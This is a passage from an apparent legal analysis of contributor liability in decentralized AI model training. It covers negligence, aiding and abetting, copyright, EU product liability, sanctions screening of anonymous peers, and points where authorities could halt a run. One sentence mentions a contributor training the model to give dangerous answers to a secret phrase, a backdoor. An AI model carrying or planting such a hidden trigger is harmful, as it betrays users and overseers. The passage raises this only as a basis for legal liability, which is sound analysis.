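The bystander would have trouble showing that the supplier owed them a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to hold a defendant liable for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. A cloud company and a marketplace owner have no such relationship, and probably don't know that the model exists. A volunteer or a paid peer knows about the model but has no more control over who downloads it. It is easier to argue that they could foresee misuse, since anyone who joins a run with open weights can guess that some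 users will misuse the model, but such a general guess is usually not enough to create a duty.

Causation is even harder to prove. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and here it almost certainly would have, because Lidin and colleagues kept spare peers active to replace any that left. An accepted peer supplied about a seventeenth of the updates in an average round. A peer that had an update accepted in every round for a week would have supplied only about 480 of the run's roughly 93,000 accepted updates, or half a percent.

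Every honest contributor can make this argument, although together they supplied nearly all the computing, so if the coordinator has no money, the victim may recover nothing. Some courts relax the causation test when many defendants each contribute a little to one injury, as with pollution. That approach would fit poorly here, because a polluter can stop polluting, while a contributor who spots a problem with the model can only leave and be replaced. Liability would also fall mostly on companies that donated under their own names, since a claimant could not easily find the people behind the blockchain accounts.

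A contributor who does something unusual is easier to hold liable. If a contributor trains the model to give dangerous answers to a secret phrase, the victim can point to a specific act by a specific account. A contributor who leaks an unfinished model before the coordinator has tested it has also done something that nobody else in the run did. Carelessness could sometimes be enough for liability, for example if a contributor ignored warnings that an intruder had taken over their machine and was sending harmful updates.

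People who work for free still have a duty to be careful. The federal Volunteer Protection Act shields some unpaid workers at nonprofits and government bodies from liability, but it would not protect someone who donates GPU time to Prime Intellect, because Prime Intellect is a business.

### Aiding and abetting

A person who helps someone else commit a wrong can also be liable for it. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much help and knowledge this liability requires. In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal antiterrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it.

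The test has three parts. Someone must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity when giving the help. And the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Courts judge whether help was substantial by the kind of act, the amount and duration of the help, and the defendant's presence, relationship with the wrongdoer, and state of mind. Courts weigh these factors together, so a defendant who gave a great deal of direct help may be liable on weaker evidence of knowledge. Justice Clarence Thomas described the core of the test as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

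All nine justices ruled for the companies. The platforms were open to everyone, and nobody alleged that the Islamic State had used them to plan the attack or received special treatment. Thomas compared the companies to phone and email providers, which don't become culpable merely by serving the public. The claim was about a failure to act, and such a claim requires strong evidence of both assistance and knowledge.

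GPU suppliers usually have a better defense than the social media companies did. The companies admittedly knew they played some role in the Islamic State's activities, whereas a supplier helps train a model before the eventual wrongdoer has downloaded it. Cloud companies are closest to the phone company in Thomas's comparison. A small marketplace owner is slightly more exposed, because Thomas relied partly on the fact that the platforms treated the Islamic State like their more than a billion other users. An owner who has three customers and learns that one of them is training a model for fraud can't claim the same indifference, and would be choosing to help that customer each time they rented to them again.

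Volunteers and paid peers help one project they have chosen, sometimes for months. That help could make them liable if the project had a criminal purpose. The Supreme Court discussed an earlier case, *Halberstam v. Welch*, in which a woman regularly laundered the goods her partner stole. She was liable for a killing during one of his burglaries, although she wasn't there, because her help was so systematic that it supported every burglary. If a coordinator announced that it was building a model to extort money from hospitals, a peer who joined anyway would be in a similar position. Covenant-72B was a general-purpose model, and its contributors had no such warning.

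Token payments change this little, because they show why a peer joined but not that the peer knew about a crime. The family in *Taamneh* also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the Islamic State, but the claim failed, partly because the family didn't say how much.

*Taamneh* interprets one federal statute, and a state court applying its own law could be stricter. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the plaintiffs claimed that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that China used to find and arrest people for their religion. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* reports that the Court's June 23 ruling bars aiding-and-abetting claims under both federal human-rights statutes the plaintiffs had used. Victims of a foreign government that misused an open model therefore couldn't sue a GPU supplier for aiding and abetting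 under those statutes. The ruling doesn't affect ordinary state tort claims or criminal law.

### Copyright

Unlike the social media companies in *Taamneh*, contributors to Covenant-72B copied other people's work onto their own machines. Each peer stored its assigned portions of the training text, much of which is presumably under copyright. Covenant AI had already converted the text into numbered tokens, but software can turn these back into words, so a court could well regard a stored portion as a copy.

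A person who makes an infringing copy is a direct infringer. American law holds them liable even if they didn't know the work was protected, though innocence can reduce the damages. The main defense is fair use, and American courts have not agreed on how far it covers AI training. The EU allows copying for text and data mining from lawfully accessible sources, but commercial users must respect a rights holder's opt-out. A peer that receives prepared portions of the training data can't easily check whether anyone opted out, so it has to rely on the coordinator.

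The practical risk is smaller than this suggests. American law generally allows statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss, only for works registered before the infringement, and most web pages are unregistered. Copyright owners also have more reason to sue the coordinator than a GPU supplier, because the coordinator chose all the text and supplied it to everyone else.

The risk also depends on the design of the run. Outside contributors to Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-2 faced less risk than those to Covenant-72B, because neither run sent them a large collection of web text.

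The law is unsettled on whether a copy of the weights is also a copy of the training text. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model's weights reproduced song lyrics the model had memorized. A week earlier the High Court in London held that an image model which stored no copyrighted pictures was not an infringing copy. Appeals could change either ruling. If the Munich view prevails, a contributor who holds the complete model could be holding copies of whatever it has memorized, even after deleting the training text. A contributor who holds only one stage of a Pluralis model would be harder to sue, since nobody can extract lyrics from that stage alone.

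Cloud companies and marketplace owners don't normally make these copies, but they could face contributory liability, which is liability for helping someone else, such as a customer, to infringe. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 25, 2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to reverse a ruling against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had shared music illegally. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, so knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. A claimant can prove intent in two ways, by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to it.

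Renting out GPUs falls well within this protection because GPUs have many lawful uses. The same rule should help every kind of contributor if a user gets the finished model to reproduce a copyrighted song. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible implications for generative AI services too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left more room for aiding-and-abetting claims.

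*Cox* doesn't protect a peer against a claim over copies it made, and could make such claims more likely. Mann points out that music companies sue internet providers partly because individual infringers are harder to find. If providers are now hard to sue successfully, rights holders have more reason to look for those who made the copies.

BitTorrent breaks a film or song into pieces that users pass to one another. In June 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that uploading pieces of a protected work can count as making it available to the public, even if a single piece is useless by itself and the software uploads it automatically. This applies only if the user agreed to use the software after learning how it works. A peer in a training run therefore can't count on its small share as a defense if it passes on protected text. But the peers that trained Covenant-72B sent one another compressed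 changes to the model, which are much further from the original text than a BitTorrent piece is from the film.

Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by routing traffic through volunteers' machines, is a comparison for people who only pass data along. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 on the case of a man who ran open Wi-Fi and two Tor exit relays, the machines where hidden traffic reaches the public internet. Somebody had used his connection to offer a computer game for download. The court set aside an injunction against him, but he still had to pay the rights holder's costs for an earlier warning, and a lower court had to consider whether he should block file-sharing. The rights holder found him because his internet address appeared on the traffic. A GPU contributor's address doesn't appear when someone misuses a finished model, so a victim is less likely to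 pursue the contributor first.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Its new rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives December 9, which was the date until an official correction in May 2026. Covenant-72B came out too early for the new rules, but they could cover a successor released in 2027.

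The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes mere information and source code. A file of weights is hard to classify because it does nothing until a program runs it, yet it determines nearly everything the program then does. If weights count as a product, individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They can't claim for financial loss alone, so these rules would not help most victims of fraud.

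The coordinator is the obvious manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has others design or manufacture a product. To hold a contributor liable, a claimant would probably have to argue that the contributor made a defective component. That argument fits GPU rental poorly, because the directive doesn't cover services as such. It includes a digital service only if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service, and a finished model works without the machines that trained it.

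The argument is stronger against a peer that submits updates. A component can be intangible, and a validator that accepts an update arguably authorizes its integration into the model. But the claimant would have to show that this update made the model defective, even though the peers averaged it with about 16 others and then changed the result thousands of times. Courts can presume a defect, or the link between a defect and the damage, when a case is technically too complex to prove, but that doesn't obviously extend to identifying which of 93,000 updates was responsible. The maker of a component also escapes liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A peer that ran the coordinator's code on the coordinator's data could usually show this.

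If a claimant did get past all this, one contributor could have to pay for all the damage, because operators liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, as business partners are. A third party's misuse doesn't reduce what an operator owes if a defect also caused the damage.

Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Under the preamble, contributing to such software doesn't count as making it available on the market. An unpaid volunteer in a noncommercial project is therefore well protected. If a company later builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developers, is responsible for the software's defects.

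Token rewards make the exemption less certain. The directive covers free products that have a business purpose, such as goods that a company gives away in a sponsorship campaign. A coordinator looks fairly commercial if it earns tokens from a subnet and its free model makes those tokens more valuable. In the coordinator's favor, the preamble's clearest signs of commerce are a price, or personal data that the supplier uses for other purposes, and people who download Covenant-72B give neither. Paying contributors could then count as just a cost of making a free product. The argument against a single peer is weaker, because the peer sells work to the network and supplies nothing to the public. A court would also have to decide whether noncommercial supply is enough when the development was commercial, since the exemption refers to software "developed *or* supplied" outside commerce.

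### What contributor terms can shift

A contract can divide losses between the people who agreed to it. AITECH's *Compute Marketplace Disclaimer* includes GPU owners among the marketplace's vendors and describes AITECH as mainly a facilitator. It limits AITECH's liability and leaves users to bear the usual risks of cloud and AI infrastructure, which could help AITECH if a customer's training run failed. An owner who lists GPUs there would need to check whether the limits also protect vendors, and whether the separate vendor terms require them to compensate AITECH for claims.

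The Apache license on Covenant-72B, by contrast, disclaims warranties and excludes most claims by users against "contributors", but it defines a contributor by reference to works of authorship submitted for inclusion. A machine-calculated compressed update may not be a work of authorship, so the license might protect Covenant AI but not the people who supplied its GPUs. Coordinators could remove this doubt by naming GPU suppliers in their license.

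Neither document binds a bystander who never accepted it. The EU directive also prevents operators from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person. But it lets a small company that makes a software component agree with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer won't later seek repayment from it. If updates count as components, a small business that joins a run has reason to ask for that promise.

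A contributor can also ask for an indemnity, a promise by the coordinator to cover claims against the contributor. It is worth only as much as the coordinator can pay. A promise from Prime Intellect, with its $130 million funding round, is worth more than one from a team whose only assets are its own tokens, because a scandal about the model could make the tokens worthless just as the claims arrived. Contributors should check just as carefully whether the terms require them to indemnify the coordinator, which could make someone who lent one machine responsible for the coordinator's legal bills.

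### Exposure of each contributor

These ratings are judgments about an honest contributor to a general-purpose model like Covenant-72B. The first three grounds assume American law. The ratings leave out sanctions offenses and the partnership debts of contributors who also help run the business.

| Contributor | Negligence | Aiding and abetting | Copyright | EU product liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
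| Cloud company | Very low | Very low | Low; the customer makes the copies | Very low |
| Owner on a marketplace | Very low | Very low, but higher after learning of a criminal purpose | Low; the customer makes the copies | Very low |
| Unpaid volunteer | Low | Low, unless the project has a known criminal purpose | Moderate if the machine stores training text | Very low for noncommercial open software |
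| Peer paid in tokens | Low, but high for deliberate sabotage | Low, unless the project has a known criminal purpose | Moderate if the machine stores training text | Low, but unsettled |

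## Sanctions and export controls when contributors are anonymous

An American coordinator can break sanctions law without knowing who its contributors are, even if no one is harmed. If a peer in Iran joins a permissionless run and the network pays that peer, the coordinator may owe a civil penalty even if it never meant to deal with Iran. Sanctions have no compute threshold or revenue test, so they already apply to runs the size of Covenant-72B.

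Sanctions forbid dealings with listed people and organizations, and with almost anyone in an embargoed territory such as Iran or North Korea. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them. Export controls govern where certain chips, software and technical knowledge may go and what people may do with them, and the Commerce Department enforces most of these. Sending controlled software to a listed company, for example, can violate both.

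### Who must comply and what a violation costs

OFAC's rules bind American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. They therefore cover both Prime Intellect and a student in Ohio who lends one GPU. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry*, the rules apply to cryptocurrency just as they do to ordinary money, and OFAC can impose civil penalties on someone who did not know of or intend a violation.

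OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised the fixed maximum to $377,700 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most sanctions programs. For a transaction of value $V$, the maximum for each violation is

$$P_{\max} = \max(\$377{,}700,\ 2V)$$

so the value of the transaction matters only above $188,850. The amount normally rises every year, but the White House budget director, Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 figures because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary price data. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

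Moving the coordinator abroad doesn't necessarily free it from US sanctions. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) also bars a foreign organization from knowingly dealing with Iran if Americans own at least half of it, hold most of its board seats or otherwise control it. OFAC can make the American owner pay the penalty. Americans also may not approve, finance or facilitate a foreigner's transaction that would be illegal for an American, or refer business involving Iran to a foreign partner. A company like Nous Research therefore could not avoid the rules by sending an Iranian GPU owner to an offshore foundation.

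### Four acts that the law treats differently

An important exemption in IEEPA lets people exchange "information or informational materials" with embargoed countries. The Iran regulations give publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs as examples but don't mention model weights. The exemption covers only material that is complete at the time of the transaction. It excludes helping someone "produce or co-produce" new material, as well as items under certain export controls.

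**Accepting computation.** The regulations forbid importing Iranian services into the United States and forbid Americans anywhere from dealing in them. Neither ban depends on payment, so accepting free GPU time from a volunteer could violate either one. The informational exemption probably doesn't apply, because the peer produces its update to order after joining the run. Whether a service is Iranian depends mainly on the contributor's location and residence, not nationality. An Iranian engineer who lives and works in Berlin isn't supplying an Iranian service unless the work is for Iran's government, an Iranian company or someone in Iran. An engineer who ordinarily lives in Tehran would be supplying one even while visiting Berlin.

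Paying an Iranian peer in tokens makes the violation easier to prove, because the ban on dealing in Iranian services expressly includes buying and financing them. The rules are stricter if the peer belongs to the Iranian government, a category broad enough to include a state university's computing cluster. The government's property is blocked, so an American who holds it must freeze it, whether or not the owner's name is on a public list.

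**Sending software or weights to the peer.** A peer needs the training program, its share of the text and a new version of the model every round. The regulations forbid exporting technology or services to Iran, and the ban on direct exports applies even if the exporter doesn't know the destination. A separate rule on releasing software or technology applies only if the person releasing it knew, or had reason to know, that it was intended for Iran. It isn't clear how the two rules interact when an unknown machine downloads a file automatically. The informational exemption may cover finished text, but it may not cover later versions of the model, which don't exist yet when the peer joins.

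The exemption is most useful when the coordinator publishes weights for everyone, because the model is finished and isn't being supplied to Iran in particular. OFAC's *Guidance on Informational Materials* confirms that the exemption works in both directions, so an American may also download a finished Iranian model. Neither document classifies weights as information, so some doubt remains about whether the exemption covers them. If the coordinator later helped an Iranian company adapt the model, that help would be a service and would need separate permission.

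Under these distinctions, Covenant AI could probably have let people in Iran download the finished Covenant-72B even if it were an American company, but it could not lawfully have let them help train the model. American contributors also faced some legal risk, because every peer downloaded and averaged all the accepted updates, whoever had made them. OFAC seems much more likely to pursue whoever ran the validator, since that party chose which work to accept.

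### An automatic payment to Iran

Suppose an American company coordinates a permissionless run and operates its validator. The network accepts one peer's updates for 30 days and automatically sends that peer tokens worth $200 a day. An investigator then establishes that the machine and its owner were in Tehran the whole time.

The company would probably first argue that the network made the payments. That argument would be weak if the validator's scores set the amounts, because the regulations cover approving or facilitating a dealing and causing someone else's violation. The argument would be stronger for a coordinator that shared control over pay, as Covenant AI did on Bittensor, although that coordinator would still have accepted the peer's work.

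The peer received $6,000 in total. If each payment is one violation, the legal maximum is

$$30 \times \$377{,}700 \approx \$11.3 \text{ million}$$

OFAC rarely seeks the maximum for a small mistake. Its enforcement guidelines set a starting amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. For payments this small, the starting amounts are:

| | The company reported itself | OFAC found out first |
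| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary case | $3,000 (half the value of the payments) | $30,000 ($1,000 per payment) |
| Egregious case | $5.7 million (half the maximum) | $11.3 million |

An honest company that had tried to screen its peers would probably fall in the top row, while one that ignored warnings about the peer could fall in the bottom row. OFAC then adjusts the amount for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the compliance program. What counts as one violation in a training run is unsettled. At one round every 21 minutes, the peer would have submitted about 2,000 updates in the month, and OFAC could in theory count each one as a separate violation.

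Once the company knows, it must stop accepting the peer's work and stop any payments it controls. If the owner is part of the Iranian government, rather than an ordinary resident of Iran, the company must also freeze any of the owner's tokens it holds and report them to OFAC, normally within ten business days. It can't retrieve tokens already in the peer's own wallet.

Removing the peer's work from the model would be just as hard, because each update was averaged with others and later updates built on the result. The company could return to a copy saved before the peer joined, but everyone would lose a month of training. The regulations don't specify whether the company may keep using the model, so it would be sensible to ask OFAC before selling anything based on the model.

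Investigators may identify an anonymous contributor long after the run. A blockchain keeps its payment records permanently, and since 2024 the US government has had ten years to bring a sanctions case. Courts have also accepted evidence that traces cryptocurrency to a person. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a service for disguising Bitcoin payments, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable.

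### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools deposits so that outsiders can't easily connect the money going in with the money coming out. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022, alleging that criminals including North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. The service ran on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, and its developers had permanently given up the power to change some of them. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the listing also covered a website and certain wallet addresses, and that six users sued, arguing that the unchangeable contracts were nobody's property.

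The trial court sided with OFAC, finding that Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could sanction and that its DAO had an interest in the contracts because they brought it revenue (BCLP, *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*). The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA gives OFAC power over property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court held that something can't be property if nobody can own it or stop others from using it (Greenberg Traurig, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, 2024).

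OFAC defines property to include contracts and services. BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) reports that the court found that an unchangeable smart contract is neither a contract nor a service. The judges also suggested that Congress might update the 1977 act to cover such software. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

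*Van Loon* would do little to protect current training networks. Two people can change the Bittensor blockchain, and Covenant AI changed the rules of its run several times during training. If developers built a training protocol that nobody could change, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning might protect the code from sanctions, at least in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where that court's rulings bind federal courts. It would not protect the code's users. An American who ran a validator on that protocol would still have to avoid Iranian peers, which would be harder because nobody could add a screening rule to the software.

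The prosecution of Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, is more relevant to someone who starts a network. The government alleges that he kept operating the service after OFAC sanctioned it. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reported in March 2026 that prosecutors wanted to retry him on both charges in October. Storm had asked the judge to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence.

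Storm's defense depends partly on whether he controlled Tornado Cash. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes him saying that he faces up to 40 years in prison over a "protocol I don't control". He considers the retrial inconsistent with the Justice Department's earlier promise not to target mixers for what their users did. The jury's deadlock leaves the sanctions question open, but the case is a warning to coordinators who say they have given up control while still running a website, collecting fees or paying for servers.

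A coordinator of a training run usually does much more than Storm says he did, since it picks the data, scores the work and publishes the result. But the government accuses Storm of knowing about large-scale crime. Criminal law requires willfulness, so a coordinator with one unidentified Iranian peer is in a far better position than Storm, but it has little protection against a civil penalty.

### GitHub and Linux

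In 2019 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran and other embargoed places, although people there could still reach public code. In January 2021, after about two years of work on its application, GitHub announced that OFAC had licensed it to offer all its services, including paid accounts, to developers in Iran. GitHub argued that access served American policy by supporting free speech and the exchange of information.

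A company that coordinates a training run can apply for the same kind of license as GitHub, but its case is weaker. GitHub wanted to give Iranians a tool for communication, whereas a training run would buy computing from them and send money into the country. A general license lets Americans provide people in Iran with certain services and software for communicating over the internet, but it probably doesn't cover AI training. If no party controls the protocol, nobody can apply on behalf of all participants. Each American participant would need their own license, which is unrealistic for a volunteer with a gaming graphics card.

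The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, is a closer parallel to a collective because thousands of people and companies contribute to it. Its maintainers each review other people's changes to one part of the code. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, removed about a dozen people from the official list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". Most of them had Russian email addresses, and some worked for Russian companies under sanctions. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later explained that people could not remain maintainers if their employer was on OFAC's list or owned by a company on it.

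The Linux project kept the code these people had already written, and they could still download the kernel. It separated publishing finished software from working with people connected to sanctioned companies, much as the exemption for informational materials does. The removal also showed that an open project can be under someone's control without being a company. A few people could edit the list of maintainers, some of them lived in the United States, and they acted when lawyers advised them to. The project gave almost no explanation at first, which angered many contributors, including some with no connection to Russia.

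Whoever runs a validator can exclude a peer as easily as Kroah-Hartman removed a maintainer. If no single validator decides for the protocol, the peer would stay until enough operators rejected it. In the meantime, American operators would have to consider leaving, since they could not make the others comply.

### Chips, weights and remote access

Sanctions depend mostly on who and where a contributor is, whereas export controls also depend on what hardware or software crosses a border. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China and some other countries. These controls cover the B200, the processor Covenant-72B's peers needed. A coordinator doesn't export a chip by accepting work from a B200 in a restricted country, but American rules also forbid using, buying or servicing an item while knowing that someone exported it illegally. A coordinator that learned a peer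 was using smuggled processors would therefore have good reason to remove that peer.

The rules on model weights are looser. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that would have required a license to export unpublished weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That left no general license requirement specific to model weights, although the department can still impose one on a particular company. Covenant-72B would not have needed a license even under the abandoned rule, because its training used about 1/210 of the threshold and its weights are published.

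Software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction are mostly outside the American export rules. An open-weight release under the Apache license fits this description well. Weights that only the peers of a run can see are harder to classify. They usually need no license for most countries, but may need one for an embargoed destination, a company on a restricted list or a military user. Under the regulations in the eCFR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also require an export license. Nationality can therefore matter for export controls even where it doesn't matter for the Iran sanctions.

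The coordinator of a permissionless run might argue that the run publishes everything continuously, because anyone can download the updates and each new version of the model. That argument could work quite well under the export rules, but it helps less with sanctions, because the coordinator is still helping to create material that doesn't exist yet.

Remote access is the largest gap in export controls. The Commerce Department has generally treated renting out a computer as a service, not as an export of the chips inside it, so a Chinese company could rent restricted GPUs in another country. In May 2025 the department warned that cloud providers may need a license if they know a customer is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or for the military intelligence services of certain countries. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which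 would extend export controls to remote access more broadly, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

Decentralized training worsens this gap, because a coordinator in a restricted country could use contributors' chips around the world without importing any. A contributor in the United States might not know who was directing the run. Kryś and colleagues still expect chip controls to be useful, and suggest that governments also look at memory speed and the connections between GPUs inside one machine. Such controls could slow the assembly of new peers but would not affect GPUs that people already own.

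The EU's dual-use regulation covers sending controlled software and technology abroad electronically, but exempts what is in the public domain. The EU's control list, as updated in 2025, has no separate entry for model weights. European asset freezes also forbid paying listed people indirectly. They are more lenient than the American rules, because people are generally not liable if they didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were violating a freeze. A European coordinator with an American employee or investor may have to consider both systems.

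### Screening contributors

American law doesn't specify how a coordinator must screen contributors. Fenwick's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* notes that OFAC requires no particular software but recommends tools such as location and identity checks, in proportion to the risk. OFAC also expects companies to start early. According to Steptoe's *OFAC Issues Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry*, the agency criticized cryptocurrency firms that waited months or years after launch, and advised them to assess their risks during beta testing. Training networks often describe their early runs as tests, but the sanctions rules have no exception for tests.

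| Choice | What it does | Cost in openness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whitelisting | The coordinator approves each contributor before the run | Strangers can't join without permission, and the coordinator gains power over them |
| Identity checks | A contributor proves who they are, and the coordinator compares the name with sanctions lists | Ends anonymity and excludes people without accepted documents |
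| Wallet and location screening | Software checks payment addresses and apparent location | Most people can still join under an account name, but some lawful users lose access |
| Withholding payment | Contributors receive tokens only after passing a check | Anyone can still do the work, but some may never receive their pay |
| Applying for a license | OFAC permits specified dealings | Could admit people whom the other choices exclude, but takes time and needs an applicant |

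A coordinator can approve contributors without identifying them, as the online handles in INTELLECT-1's acknowledgments suggest. Whitelisting protects the coordinator only when approval includes an identity check or other reliable evidence of who the contributor is.

Withholding payment leaves the run open but solves only part of the problem, because the coordinator has still accepted the peer's computation and sent it the model. The coordinator also owes an honest contributor an explanation if a faulty match delays their tokens. A permissionless network would probably do better to screen peers before the validator's decision. Anyone could then watch the run and download its published versions, but only screened peers could submit updates or earn tokens. This would follow the law's distinction between reading a finished work and helping to make a new one.

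Screening by wallet and location preserves the most openness and may be proportionate for a small run with modest payments. Identity checks become easier to justify as payments grow. They also create a record that other people could demand, which would weaken the practical protection against lawsuits that anonymity gives contributors. A coordinator could limit this by having an outside company hold the documents and confirm only that a person has passed, though a court could still order the company to hand over the documents.

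All these methods can fail, and a coordinator can be civilly liable under American law even if it did its best to prevent violations. Screening lowers the number of violations and the likely penalty for those that remain. Under current American law, a coordinator can't keep membership open and eliminate the remaining risk unless OFAC grants it a license or exempts this kind of collaboration generally.

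## What authorities can stop during and after a run

An authority with power over whoever operated Covenant-72B's validator could probably have stopped the run within one 21-minute round. No authority can take back the finished model, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them. Nobody has shown that the run broke any law, so the orders discussed here are hypothetical for Covenant-72B. A later run might well give an authority grounds to act.

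### Before a run starts

Neither the United States nor the EU requires permission to start training a model, so an authority that wants to prevent a run needs other grounds, such as a sanctions violation or a copyright claim. It will rarely have much evidence before training begins, but it may know about the run, because a permissionless project has to advertise for peers. Identity checks and safety tests are also easiest for a coordinator to add at this stage, so an informal request could achieve more than a later order.

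President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried a more systematic approach. As Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes it, cloud providers had to report clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It would have missed Covenant-72B anyway. With 20 accepted peers of eight B200s each, the run's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic was about

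$$160 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) = 3.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

or 1/280 of the reporting level, and the machines were not in one cluster. A threshold low enough to catch a single peer would also catch a great many ordinary customers who rent one eight-GPU machine.

Checking customers' identities would work better for runs of this size. Ansari describes proposals under which a cloud company would record who owns the customer, who its key staff are and what the computing is for. Cloud companies already record the chip type, hours used and network traffic for billing. Software can also recognize AI training from power and network use. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but it does worse when several providers share the work, as they may in a collective.

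### During training

The table lists the parties that a run like Covenant-72B depends on. An authority would need legal grounds to act against each one, and an order to a foreign party may be hard to enforce.

| Party or service | Who could act, and how | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | A court, by injunction; the US Commerce Department, by requiring an export license; the European Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model on the EU market | Changes to the design, the supply of data and the release would stop |
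| Validator's operator | A court, by injunction; OFAC, if the operator deals with sanctioned people | Peers would have no common list of updates, so training would halt |
| Holders of Bittensor's upgrade keys | A court with power over them | They could pause the blockchain, which would interrupt every project on it |
| Cloudflare | A court, by injunction or warrant; a copyright owner, by a removal notice; an EU country's authorities, by an order about specific illegal content | Peers could not exchange updates until the coordinator arranged other storage |
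| GPU suppliers | A court, by subpoena or injunction; the Commerce Department, for export violations | The run would lose peers and might slow down |
| Token exchanges | OFAC, by blocking property; EU financial regulators, by suspending trading for up to 30 working days at a time | Contributors would find it harder to sell their pay |
| Code repository | A court; a copyright owner, by a removal notice | Newcomers and updates would be delayed, but existing peers would keep their copies |
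| Host of the weights | The same parties as for Cloudflare | Downloads from that site would stop |

The validator is the best target during training because it is the only one on the list whose loss would stop the run at once and affect little else. If Covenant AI operated it, one order to Covenant AI would be enough. If someone else did, an American court could still bind that person, because federal injunctions also cover people who have notice of the order and knowingly act together with the defendant. But the operator might deny acting together with the defendant, and the court would first have to find out who and where the operator was.

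An order requiring the holders of Bittensor's keys to pause the network would be much cruder, because it would also stop the pay of people working on unrelated projects. A judge with a narrower option would probably refuse to issue it.

Cloudflare is an American company, so American courts can reach it easily. An investigator could list the storage accounts to cover in an order, because every participant could see where the others kept their files. The files may be more useful as evidence than for stopping the run. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, the government can ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days, with one renewal, while it seeks a warrant for their contents.

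Copyright owners can act without first going to court. American law protects a host from damages for its customers' infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. Covenant AI kept its prepared training text in online storage, so a publisher that found its articles there could have sent the host a notice. The publisher would have had to identify the works, though, and removing a few files from a trillion-token collection would hardly have affected the training.

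Acting against contributors is a slow way to stop a run. If an order removed half of the accepted peers and nobody replaced them, the remaining training would take twice as long, but some of the run's spare peers could have filled the gaps. An order to a cloud company would disrupt the run more if many peers rented from it.

Action against token exchanges would also work slowly, because GPUs keep training when a token's price falls. Contributors would leave as their pay lost value, particularly those who rented their machines. Everyone holding the token would lose money too, including people with no connection to the run.

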